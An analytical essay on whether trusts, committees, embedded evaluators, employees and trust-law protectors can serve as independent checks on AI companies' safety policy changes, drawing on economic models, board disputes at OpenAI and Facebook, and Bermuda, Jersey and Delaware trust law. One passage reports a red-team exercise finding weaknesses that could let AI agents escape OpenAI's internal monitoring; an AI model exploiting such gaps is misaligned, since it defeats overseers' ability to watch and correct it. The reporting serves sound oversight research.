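The easiest way to test whether two bodies hold separate vetoes is to ask who proposed each member, who could have refused them, and who can remove them or decline to renew their term. If the answers for both bodies lead to the same few people, the second veto will probably add little. Counting shared members is just as easy, and nine out of 11 is close to complete overlap.

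One-year terms let a trust replace a weak member quickly, but they also mean that a trustee who often objects must keep the support of colleagues every year. If a majority is enough to elect trustees, any three of five could replace the other two within a year. Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms so that they have less to fear from the politicians who appoint them. A single term of five or six years, with one trustee leaving each year or so, would give Anthropic's trustees some of the same protection, but it would also make a poor choice harder to correct.

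Recorded dissent is the most direct test, but a short record is weak evidence. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. A body that objected as rarely as the Israeli boards did, to about 2.5% of decisions, would have about an 82% chance (0.975⁸) of objecting to none of the eight revisions. It would have to make roughly 120 decisions to be 95% likely to object at least once. Even a body that objected to a fifth of revisions would have about a 17% chance of objecting to none of the eight.

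Anthropic and OpenAI could make the test more informative by publishing, along with votes, the first draft of a revision, the questions trustees or committee members asked about it, and the passages managers changed in reply. With these records, even a single revision that everybody eventually approved would show whether the second body wanted something different from the first.

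## Approving bodies that depend on management for information

A trust or committee with its own views and a right of consent may still approve whatever managers propose, because managers know much more about the company's AI models. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

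In the model, a superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for one to recommend. Either may fail to learn what the projects are worth. If the superior knows, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise it accepts the recommendation, because the two share some interests and a blind choice would probably be worse. If the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. For example, if trustees understood a proposal one time in five and managers understood it nine times in ten, the managers would have real authority 72% of the time.

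The superior can also choose no project. For a safety policy, that means keeping the existing rules, so uninformed trustees have a reason to approve a change only if they think management's proposals are usually better than those rules. Lack of time makes rubber-stamping more likely. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to accept the annual report as it is.

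Adding bodies can make this worse, because superiors who share the benefit of a good decision each have less reason to investigate. Suppose the cost of investigating rises with the square of the chance of learning the facts, and a sole superior would have a 50% chance of learning them. If the subordinate's effort stays fixed, two superiors who split the benefit would each have a 20% chance. The chance that at least one learns the facts would be 36%, and with three superiors it would be about 33%. Trustees and evaluators who care about safety for its own sake don't split the benefit, but those who mainly want credit for a good decision might.

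Managers also decide how much to tell the people above them. In the model, β is the share of its benefit that a subordinate can expect to keep if the superior makes the choice, and e is the probability that the subordinate knows the facts. The subordinate gains from helping the superior investigate only if β is greater than e. Managers at an AI company almost certainly know the facts, so e is close to 1. They therefore gain from informing the trustees only if the trustees' choice would suit them nearly as well as their own.

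Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, reached a similar result for company boards. A CEO who shares information gets better advice, but an informed board also interferes more. An independent board interferes the most, so the CEO has a reason to tell it less. Shareholders may therefore sometimes do better with a friendlier board.

### What a second check adds

Suppose that 30% of proposals to loosen a safety policy are unsafe. Management's report reveals the danger in half of the unsafe proposals and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 proposals, the 70 safe ones all get a clean report, and so do 15 of the 30 unsafe ones. A proposal with a clean report therefore has a 15/85, or about 18%, chance of being unsafe. That chance stays the same however many bodies read the report, because they all get the same information.

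An independent second check of equal quality would catch half of the remaining 15 unsafe proposals. That leaves 7.5 unsafe proposals among 77.5, a risk of about 10%. In general, if a share p of proposals is unsafe and each of k independent checks misses a danger with probability m, the risk after k clean results is

pmᵏ/(1 − p + pmᵏ).

Many real checks are only partly independent, because the people doing them rely on the company's data. The middle column of the table covers the case where each added check repeats management's result half the time.

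| Bodies that approve | All read management's report | Added checks partly independent | Added checks independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 11% | 5% |

After one clean report, approving a loosening does more good than harm on average only if the harm from an unsafe loosening is less than 4.7 times the benefit of a safe one (70/15). With an independent second check, the limit rises to 9.3.

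The same numbers illustrate Adams and Ferreira's problem. Suppose a lenient trust gets the full report but approves one in five of the proposals that the report identifies as unsafe. Out of 100 proposals, it approves 18 unsafe ones: the 15 that the report missed and 3 of the 15 that it identified. Now suppose a strict trust refuses every proposal with a reported danger, and managers respond by omitting half of the dangers they find. The strict trust then approves 22 or 23 unsafe proposals, more than the lenient one.

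### Cases of incomplete information

Former OpenAI director Helen Toner, who left the board in November 2023, gave the best-known account of a board that lacked information. On a podcast in May 2024, she said the directors learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She also said Sam Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

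In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes two more incidents. Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. After a long board meeting, an employee stopped one of the directors and revealed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

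OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and Altman's conduct had not required it. Taylor's response addresses why the board acted but not most of Toner's specific claims. Still, some of the omissions may have been innocent. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and managers may not have thought the release important enough to mention.

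Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its decisions about users' posts, had a similar problem in 2021. Facebook ran a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before moderators removed them. The company didn't mention the programme when it asked the board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension. When the board asked about cross-check, Facebook said it used the programme for only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that the programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020.

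The Oversight Board had its own staff and a $130 million trust fund, but it learned the scale of Facebook's cross-check programme from a newspaper. It concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook accepted that its wording could mislead, and said the number of cross-check decisions had seemed small beside the millions of moderation decisions it made each day. It then gave the board documents and asked it to review the programme.

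Even honest managers can be unaware of problems. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research each sent an employee into OpenAI for three weeks to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe the testers' access to the internal code, the monitor's configuration and about a dozen staff. They found several new weaknesses that could, in principle, have let agents escape monitoring. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

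If OpenAI's managers didn't already know about these weaknesses, even a candid report from them to the Safety and Security Committee would have omitted the weaknesses. The testers' full 61-page report went to OpenAI researchers and security staff. A committee with a veto would need the right to receive such reports directly.

### Outside review at the trust's request

In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which gives it a possible second check. The trustees can ask for a public or private review of all or part of any report. Without a request, Anthropic must obtain a review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that an outside expert could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must understand how tests can mislead and have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic may withhold information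 from them only when necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

In March, before the trust had this power, GovAI complained that Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. The trustees can now use this power to challenge Anthropic's redactions and its judgment of its progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the trustees had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and recommended that they request one next time.

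METR's review of the February report illustrates what a reviewer can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

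Managers can still withhold information by leaving it out of the report, as long as nobody thinks to ask about it. Anthropic's staff write the report and choose the evidence, and the company expects only to "invest some time" in follow-up questions. This kind of review therefore belongs in the middle column of the table.

Timing is another weakness. Reviewers receive a report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the two bodies consider the report, but it doesn't yet require this. When a risk report needs the trust's approval, the trustees could refuse to decide until the review arrives. They have no such power over changes to the safety policy, and the right to request a review doesn't cover those changes. Extending that right to any proposed loosening of the policy would be a modest amendment.

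### Evaluators inside the company

Some outside evaluators now work on AI companies' premises, so they depend less on finished reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop during training and talk directly to staff. Anthropic extended such access to METR, aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

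OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They have less access than employees do. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

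Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

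These restrictions matter less if the approving body can read the evaluators' findings before anyone redacts them. Trustees and committee members already handle confidential material, so a company could give them the full text without making its secrets public. The company could still limit what evaluators examine or end the arrangement. Evaluators also rely on what companies give them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, drew partly on models and information that the participants shared. Companies gain further influence by paying evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

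### Direct reports from staff

Employees often know what a management report leaves out. An employee told a director about the test in India, and Hagey reports that two senior figures, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, supplied much of the evidence that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman. A board can't rely on chance meetings or on senior people risking their jobs, so it needs a formal channel for employees to report concerns.

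Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously. They can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, one of the possible recipients must be a director. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation, and its contracts must not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and prompt notice of any that the company finds to be true and to involve a material safety risk.

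None of these rules gives the trust a copy. Managers also investigate most complaints, so they influence which ones count as substantiated and how the board's quarterly update describes them. The larger gap is that the channel covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks managers are misleading the board about a proposed change to the policy isn't reporting a breach, and may have nowhere obvious to go. Anthropic could let staff write directly to the trustees about any proposal, and give staff the draft in time to do so.

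Managers can still limit how many people know enough to object. Suppose ten employees understand a danger and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 65%. If managers restrict the information to three people, that chance falls to 27%. Anthropic requires that at least 200 employees see each unredacted risk report, which is a useful minimum, but it has no equivalent rule for the evidence behind a policy change.

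### Technical staff and a budget

Anthropic must brief its trustees regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. But these briefings also come from management, and part-time trustees may not know which questions to ask. Two or three engineers who worked for the trust could read test logs, repeat an evaluation or explain to the trustees why a result looks odd. The METR exercise at OpenAI suggests that a very small team can find important problems if it has good access.

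The trust itself would have to hire such a team and set its pay. The trust would also need a budget that managers couldn't cut after an unwelcome finding, such as a fixed sum for several years. It would make sense to bar both the engineers on the team and the trustees from taking a job at the company soon after they leave their roles.

An approving body needs access to information as well as money. The Oversight Board could afford investigators, but the facts about cross-check were inside Facebook's systems. A trust's engineers would need a written right to enter the company's systems and speak to employees without permission. Even then, managers could discuss a sensitive decision in person or keep a new project off the systems that the engineers knew about. Managers might be more likely to do this if the engineers were strict, as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict.

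### A duty of candour

A duty of candour would require managers to tell trustees, without being asked, anything a reasonable trustee would want to know. Officers of Delaware companies, including Anthropic, already have a similar duty to their boards. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue a CEO for allegedly negotiating a merger without telling his board about a proposal to raise his pay. The trust is not part of Anthropic's board, so it would need its own right to this information, in the policy or in a contract.

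For each proposal, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could sign a statement listing unfavourable test results, staff objections and questions that nobody has investigated. If they refused, the trustees would learn something from the refusal, much as readers of Apollo's reports will when OpenAI declines to confirm a finding. Trustees with a right of consent could also reject the proposal until managers answered their questions.

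Managers could still give answers that were accurate but misleading, as Facebook arguably did about cross-check. They might also avoid running a test because they would have to disclose the result. And candour can't reveal dangers that managers have missed. In the earlier example, if managers left out half of the dangers they found, the risk after a clean report would be about 24%. If they fully obeyed a duty of candour, the risk would fall to 18%, but lowering it to 10% would take a separate check.

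## Consent rights and trust protectors in private trust law

A company that gave its trust a right of consent would have to decide what the trustees may consider when they use it. Lawyers who draft family trusts have faced the same question for about forty years, and many left it unanswered. In March 2026 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, ruled on how to interpret trusts that don't address it.

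In an ordinary trust, a person called the settlor hands property to trustees, who must manage it for the beneficiaries under a document called the trust deed. Some deeds also appoint a protector, who isn't a trustee but can block some of the trustees' decisions. The Privy Council's judgment in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026) explains that protectors became common in offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s. A family in England might move its trust to Bermuda, where the professional trustees hardly knew the family, and would want somebody closer to keep a check on the trustees.

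The terms of trust law are confusing when applied to an AI company. The board corresponds to the trustees of a family trust because it makes the decision. A body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would, despite its name, correspond to the protector if it had a right of consent.

### From proposal to refusal

According to Taylor Wessing's *Protectors power to consent to trustee decision* (2021), trust deeds commonly require the protector's consent to changes in the trust's terms, usually in writing and in advance. The trustees draft the amendment and send it to the protector, who may ask why they want it. If the protector consents, the trustees can sign the amendment. If not, the old terms stay in force, and the trustees can revise the proposal, drop it or go to court.

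Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, a trustee who asked for consent and didn't get it is not liable for the resulting loss, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Directors of an AI company might want similar protection if shareholders sued them over a delayed change to its safety policy.

The deed that the Privy Council examined shows how much the strength of a consent requirement depends on its detailed terms. It barred the trustees from distributing capital, or from selling or voting certain shares, without the protectors' prior written consent. But the protectors could waive the requirement for one decision or for all decisions, and could give up their powers permanently. If the protectors disagreed among themselves, the trustees only had to consult them before going ahead.

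That last rule would make a veto over a safety policy very weak, because an interest that captured one protector could get its change through. If a majority of three protectors had to consent, it would need to capture two. Under the capture risks assumed earlier, capturing one is nearly five times as likely as capturing two. Under Delaware's default rule, three or more people who share a power act by majority, and two must act together.

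### Whether a protector may judge the merits

The Privy Council case concerned a group of family trusts, known as the X Trusts, that held a large stake in one company. In 2017 the trustees began planning to divide assets worth billions of pounds between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two thirds to one third. The protectors thought the split was unfair. They also feared that the shares would lose value if the branches couldn't agree on how to vote them. The trustees asked Bermuda's Supreme Court whether the protectors could refuse consent for such reasons.

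Under the narrow reading of a consent clause, the protector must consent to any decision that a reasonable and properly informed body of trustees could make. Under the wide reading, the protector also judges the decision's merits independently and may refuse consent even if the decision meets that standard.

Bermuda's Supreme Court chose the narrow reading in 2021, and its Court of Appeal agreed in 2023. Both reasoned that the deeds gave the trustees the power to deal with the property, so the protectors' role was secondary. The Court of Appeal thought a protector should be a watchdog, and that one who could refuse consent on the merits would in effect make the final decision. Both courts also worried about deadlock. On the narrow reading, a judge can settle any dispute by deciding whether the trustees' plan is lawful. If protectors could refuse on the merits, a judge would have no such test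 for settling a reasonable disagreement between them and the trustees.

Jersey's Royal Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, in a case about two family trusts, Piedmont and Riviera. Their protector had opposed the trustees' 2019 plan for dividing the assets, and later consented to a revised one. According to WTLR's *Re Piedmont Trust and Riviera Trust* (2022), some of the grandchildren argued that the refusal had been wrong because a protector's role was like that of a court asked to approve a momentous decision. The judge, Sir Michael Birt, disagreed. Settlors usually appoint a trusted friend or adviser as protector, and he saw no reason to choose such a person for a job that called for a lawyer. A protector limited to reviewing decisions as a court does would also add almost nothing, since trustees can already ask a court to check that a decision is rational.

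The Privy Council unanimously adopted the wide reading for the X Trusts. Briggs and Richards started from the principle that when a document requires one person to get another's consent, the second person can ordinarily refuse for any reason, subject perhaps to a duty of good faith. For example, a landlord whose lease requires consent before the tenant keeps a pet doesn't have to be reasonable, unless the lease or a statute requires it. The X Trusts' deeds put no express limit on the protectors' reasons for refusing, and the judges saw no basis for adding the limit in the narrow reading.

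The Privy Council also drew the opposite conclusion from clauses that the Court of Appeal had relied on. The Court of Appeal thought the power to waive consent made the protectors look less important. The Privy Council found it strange that someone whose job was to catch unlawful acts could give up that job permanently. It also saw little sense in trustees going ahead over the objection of a protector who thought their plan was illegal. The deeds required consent only for a few major decisions, whereas a settlor worried about legality would probably have wanted a check on many more.

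The ruling binds courts in Bermuda and is likely to be highly persuasive elsewhere, according to the law firm Wedlake Bell. It doesn't bind American courts, and it sets only a default, so a deed can still choose the narrow reading. Doherty warns in *The role of the protector* that protectors may now have to follow the same rigorous process as trustees, which would add cost and increase the risk of deadlock. Doherty's firm acted for the losing side, but the cost concern also applies to AI companies, since a trust would need its own technical staff to judge the merits of a policy change. The Privy Council accepted that deadlock could happen and treated it as a deliberate part of the design.

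Even on the wide reading, a protector is not a second trustee. Birt held that it would be an abuse for a protector to say it would consent to only one particular decision. A protector should often accept a proposal that is good for the beneficiaries, even if another would have been better. In the worked example, a trust that prefers 60 would therefore accept a cut from 70 to just above 50, but could not insist on 60. The wide reading gives the trust a real veto but leaves the power to propose with the board.

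### The duties of a protector

A fiduciary is someone who must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. In the X Trusts case, everyone agreed that the protectors were fiduciaries. They could not profit from the role or act under a conflict of interest, and they could use their powers only for the purposes for which the powers were given. As an example of abuse, Briggs and Richards describe protectors who use a veto to push trustees into accepting their views on another matter.

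If the same duties applied to a body with a veto over a safety policy, they would forbid most hold-up, such as an evaluator refusing consent until it got a larger contract. They might also restrict side deals made for a good cause. Anthropic's trustees could probably have asked for outside reviews of risk reports in return for accepting the February 2026 revision, because the reviews were part of the same policy. They would have found it much harder to defend asking for a say over the company's military contracts.

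American statutes mostly make protectors fiduciaries too. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017), a model law that states can adopt, uses the term "trust director" for a person with power over a trustee's decisions. The Colorado Bar Association (2018) notes that the Act applies even if the deed uses another term, such as "trust protector". Under Vermont's version (Vermont Statutes Online, *Duty and liability of trust director*), the director has the same fiduciary duty and liability as a trustee in a similar position. A deed can reduce that duty only as far as it could reduce a trustee's. This duty fits the wide reading better, since a trustee has to consider the merits of a decision.

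Delaware gives settlors more freedom. Anyone with authority to "direct, consent to or disapprove" a trustee's decisions is a fiduciary by default, but the settlor can provide otherwise in the trust deed. A speaker in the ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts* asked whom a beneficiary could sue if the person directing the trustee owed no duty and the trustee was excused for following instructions. An AI company that freed its approving bodies from fiduciary duty in the same way would leave nobody accountable for a careless approval.

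### Removal and vacancies

In Delaware, a trust deed can specify who may remove a protector and on what grounds. The Court of Chancery, the state's business and trusts court, can also remove one on its own initiative or at the request of the settlor, a beneficiary or another officeholder of the trust. The court's grounds include a breach of trust, unfitness, a substantial change in circumstances, and hostility between officeholders that threatens the efficient running of the trust.

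That last ground could be a problem for a body whose job includes refusing consent. If a company is the settlor of the trust that checks it, the company can ask the court to remove trustees after a series of refusals, and can cite the resulting bad feeling as evidence. The court would still have to consider the settlor's stated intentions, so the trust agreement should state that disagreement over a policy change isn't hostility.

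In a more serious case in Jersey in 2012, beneficiaries asked the court to remove a protector who believed he should make sure that the trustees followed the settlors' wishes. The court held that his paramount duty was to the beneficiaries, and it blamed the breakdown in relations on his mistaken view of the role. A trustee at an AI company who deferred to its founders would make much the same mistake.

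Under the X Trusts' deed, the trustees can act without the protector's consent if there is no protector. This keeps a family's affairs moving, but at an AI company, people who wanted to avoid a veto could do so by delaying an appointment. The deed in *Rawcliffe v Steele* had no such rule. The trust could not function without a protector, so the Isle of Man's appeal court held that it had the power to appoint one.

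Delaware's rules on vacancies changed in July 2026. If a deed requires somebody to fill a post and they haven't done so within 60 days of learning of the vacancy, the law treats them as having declined. The beneficiaries can then unanimously choose a successor if the deed provides no other workable method. But the statute doesn't require anyone to fill a protector's post unless the deed does, and a trust without beneficiaries would need another way to choose a successor.

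### Refusals in bad faith

Courts generally do not overturn a protector's honest refusal. Delaware treats a fiduciary's use of discretion as proper unless a court finds an abuse of that discretion. A trust deed can excuse a protector from liability for negligence and even recklessness, but not for wilful misconduct, which the Delaware Code defines as intentional wrongdoing that is malicious, fraudulent or aimed at an unconscionable advantage. Blocking a change in order to help a competitor would probably be wilful misconduct. A protector who refused without reading the proposal might not be liable, although the court could still remove them.

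A trust deed may not be able to free a protector to act selfishly. In a 2013 Bermuda case, a protector who was also the main beneficiary refused to let another beneficiary see the trust's accounts. The deed said he owed no fiduciary duty to anyone. The Court of Appeal held that he still had to decide in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries.

Judges can examine a protector's refusal when trustees ask them to approve the blocked decision. In the Jersey case described in Mondaq's *In the Representation of Summit Services*, a protector refused to agree to the division of a trust, but the court examined the refusal and approved the trustee's decision. So a veto that appears absolute in the trust's terms may be weaker in court, even in a jurisdiction that accepts the wide reading. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse* considers whether protectors will now ask courts to approve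 their refusals in advance. Advance approval would protect cautious protectors, but it could take months.

### Enforcing a trust that has no beneficiaries

Beneficiaries can sue trustees who ignore the trust deed. A purpose trust exists to pursue an aim and may have no beneficiaries, so the law has to give somebody else the right to sue. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law, so Delaware's rules are probably relevant, although the trust agreement can change many of them.

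The Delaware General Assembly rewrote those rules in August 2025 with *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*. Under the act, the trust agreement can name an enforcer, who is a fiduciary by default and can take the trustees to court. If the agreement names no one, or the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" is not enough. The agreement can also give one person the exclusive right to enforce it.

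These rules exclude most of the people a safety policy protects. Someone who fears a pandemic caused with the help of AI has the same interest as everybody else, so a court would probably turn them away. The settlor can also sue to enforce a purpose trust, but this is little help if the settlor is the company the trust is supposed to check. A named enforcer with no ties to the company would be more useful, especially one with a budget for lawyers.

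An enforcer can only make trustees follow the trust agreement. If the agreement let trustees approve policy changes as they saw fit, an enforcer could challenge a corrupt approval but would have little chance of overturning one made by honest mistake.

### A consent clause for a safety policy

A safety policy is not a trust deed, so courts wouldn't automatically apply the law of protectors to it. The Privy Council based its reasoning about consent on the ordinary reading of legal documents, so that reasoning could carry over, but most of the duties arose because the protectors were fiduciaries. A company would therefore do well to write both the meaning of consent and the duties into the clause. The following outline uses a trust as the consenting body.

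1. **Consent.** The board may not adopt a change covered by this clause without the trust's prior written consent. Until the trust consents, the existing policy applies.
2. **Judgement.** The trust decides for itself whether the change is consistent with the policy's purpose of limiting severe risks. It may refuse a change that a reasonable board could adopt.
3. **Proper use.** The trust may not refuse in order to benefit itself or its trustees, or to win a concession on an unrelated matter.
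4. **Information.** Managers give the trust the full text, their reasons and the evidence on both sides, and answer its questions.
5. **Reasons.** The trust explains a refusal in writing and may suggest amendments.
6. **Voting.** A majority of the trustees in office must vote to consent. Silence or a tied vote is not consent.
7. **Vacancies.** The requirement continues while seats are empty. If fewer than three trustees are in office, the change waits.
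8. **Waiver.** The trust may not waive this clause in general or give up its powers under it.
9. **Enforcement.** The trust or a named enforcer may go to court to stop a change made without consent.

The second sentence of the judgement term is still useful despite the Privy Council's ruling. A court in Delaware or California might read an unqualified consent requirement narrowly, as four judges in Bermuda did before the Privy Council overruled them.

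Suppose the policy requires outside experts to test, before release, whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. Managers propose to let the company's own staff run the tests, with outsiders checking a sample afterwards. The board reads the evidence and hears from two scientists who disagree about the danger, then approves the change because it would save three weeks per release. The trustees conclude that the company's staff are too likely to miss something.

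The trustees must consent under the narrow reading, because a reasonable board could side with either scientist. Under the wide reading they can refuse, in which case the outside tests continue. The table shows how the result depends on what the trustees find.

| What the trustees find | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The board considered the evidence properly, but the risk seems too high | Must consent | May refuse |
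| Managers hid a failed test from the board | Should refuse | Should refuse |
| The new rule is better than the old one, though not ideal | Must consent | Should normally consent |
| The change is sound, but refusing might win the trust a larger budget | Must consent | May not refuse for that reason |

The worked example shows how much the choice between narrow and wide consent could matter. On its scale, the policy stands at 70, the board wants 40 and the trust wants 60. If a reasonable board could choose anything from 35 to 85, a trust with narrow consent must let the policy fall to 40, as if it had no veto. If the lowest reasonable choice were 45, the policy would fall to 45. With wide consent, it would fall only to 50.

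Narrow consent has some advantages. Trustees with little technical knowledge may be better at checking whether the board saw all the test results than at judging the results themselves, and a court can settle the disputes more easily. But under the narrow reading, trustees would probably have had to consent to Anthropic's February 2026 revision even if they were convinced that the company's argument about its rivals was wrong, because a reasonable board could accept that argument.

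## Employees as a consenting body

The employees who build and test the models often know enough to judge a policy change on its merits, which part-time trustees may struggle to do. A rule could therefore require a majority of these employees to agree before a safety policy changes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives its staff this right.

Employees find wrongdoing that official monitors miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator.

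A company would also find it harder to defy its staff than its trustees, because it could lose the engineers who build its next model, whereas overriding the trustees might lose it a few part-time advisers. And managers can't easily pressure thousands of employees in private without somebody revealing it.

Fear of dismissal seriously weakens employees as a consenting body. In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

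Employees of AI companies also usually own shares. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options in years when the companies were allegedly misreporting their finances. Companies that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if employees with more to lose stay quiet.

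Employers can also use shares as a threat. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox published them, and Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

### Money and the size of the electorate

Suppose that loosening a safety rule would raise a company's value by 3%. If each voter held $2 million in shares, each would gain $60,000. A 3% rise is modest for a listed company. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7% above their offer price of $83.

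One person's vote changes the result only if the other voters split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the probability of an even split among an odd number n of voters is approximately

√(2/(π(n − 1))).

The table multiplies the exact probability by $60,000 to give the expected gain from voting for the change.

| Voters | Chance that one vote decides | Expected gain from voting yes |
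|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | $22,500 |
| 25 | 16.1% | $9,700 |
| 201 | 5.6% | $3,400 |
| 2,001 | 1.8% | $1,100 |

In a large electorate, one vote is unlikely to change the result, so an employee gives up little by voting with their conscience against their financial interest. But they also have less reason to spend a day reading the evidence, and may just follow the CEO. The share price is also a common cause in the sense used earlier, because it can push the board, investors and staff towards the same decision. A vote by shareholding employees therefore adds less protection than one would expect from the number of people voting.

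Self-selection may also bring employees' views closer to the board's. People who think a company is reckless are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure removed someone who would probably have voted against a looser policy. Selection can have the opposite effect at a company that recruits people who worry about AI. Anthropic's staff could well be stricter than a board under pressure from investors, at least for a time.

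### German codetermination

Germany has the longest experience of giving employees formal power over company decisions, an arrangement called codetermination. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board. Employees elect some of the supervisory board's members.

In most companies with more than 500 employees, employee representatives fill a third of the board seats. They can question managers and see board papers, but they lose any vote in which the shareholders' representatives unite against them.

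In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, employee representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board. This does not give them a veto, because the shareholders' representatives can decide who casts the tie-breaking vote. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority, and if no candidate reaches that, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone. If a vote ties twice, the chair gets a second vote. On a board of 20, a united shareholders' side therefore wins by 11 votes to 10. Employees can win only if at least one of the shareholders' representatives joins them or abstains.

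Volkswagen is an exception. The Volkswagen Act, which West Germany passed in 1960 when it privatised the carmaker, requires two thirds of the supervisory board's members, or 14 of 20, to approve building or moving a plant. Employees hold ten seats, so they can block the decision by themselves, and the chair's second vote doesn't help the shareholders. The shareholders' side needs at least four employee representatives to vote with it.

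The Volkswagen Act requires a special majority for building or moving plants but not for closing them, and it leaves most other decisions to ordinary majorities. When Volkswagen considered closing German plants in 2024, its employees resisted with strikes and bargaining. A deal that December kept the plants open but planned for more than 35,000 job cuts by 2030. An AI company could likewise require employees' consent for one class of decision, but managers might then look for a similar decision that the wording omits.

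German employees can also elect a works council, a body that represents staff at a particular workplace. Employers need the council's consent to change daily working hours or to use technology that monitors staff, though a conciliation board can settle a disagreement. An employer must consult the council before dismissing someone but may go ahead over its objection. If an employer with more than 20 staff plans to close a plant, it must consult the council and negotiate compensation, but the council can't forbid the closure. Because the council's power is mainly over how people work, German law gives it little power over most of an AI safety policy, which concerns the company's products.

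Volkswagen also shows that an interested party can capture employee representatives. Its managers secretly paid Klaus Volkert, the head of the works council, almost €2 million in special bonuses over about a decade. A court sentenced him to prison in 2008. Buying the agreement of thousands of employees would have cost far more, but the employees had given much of their influence to Volkert.

### What the studies measured

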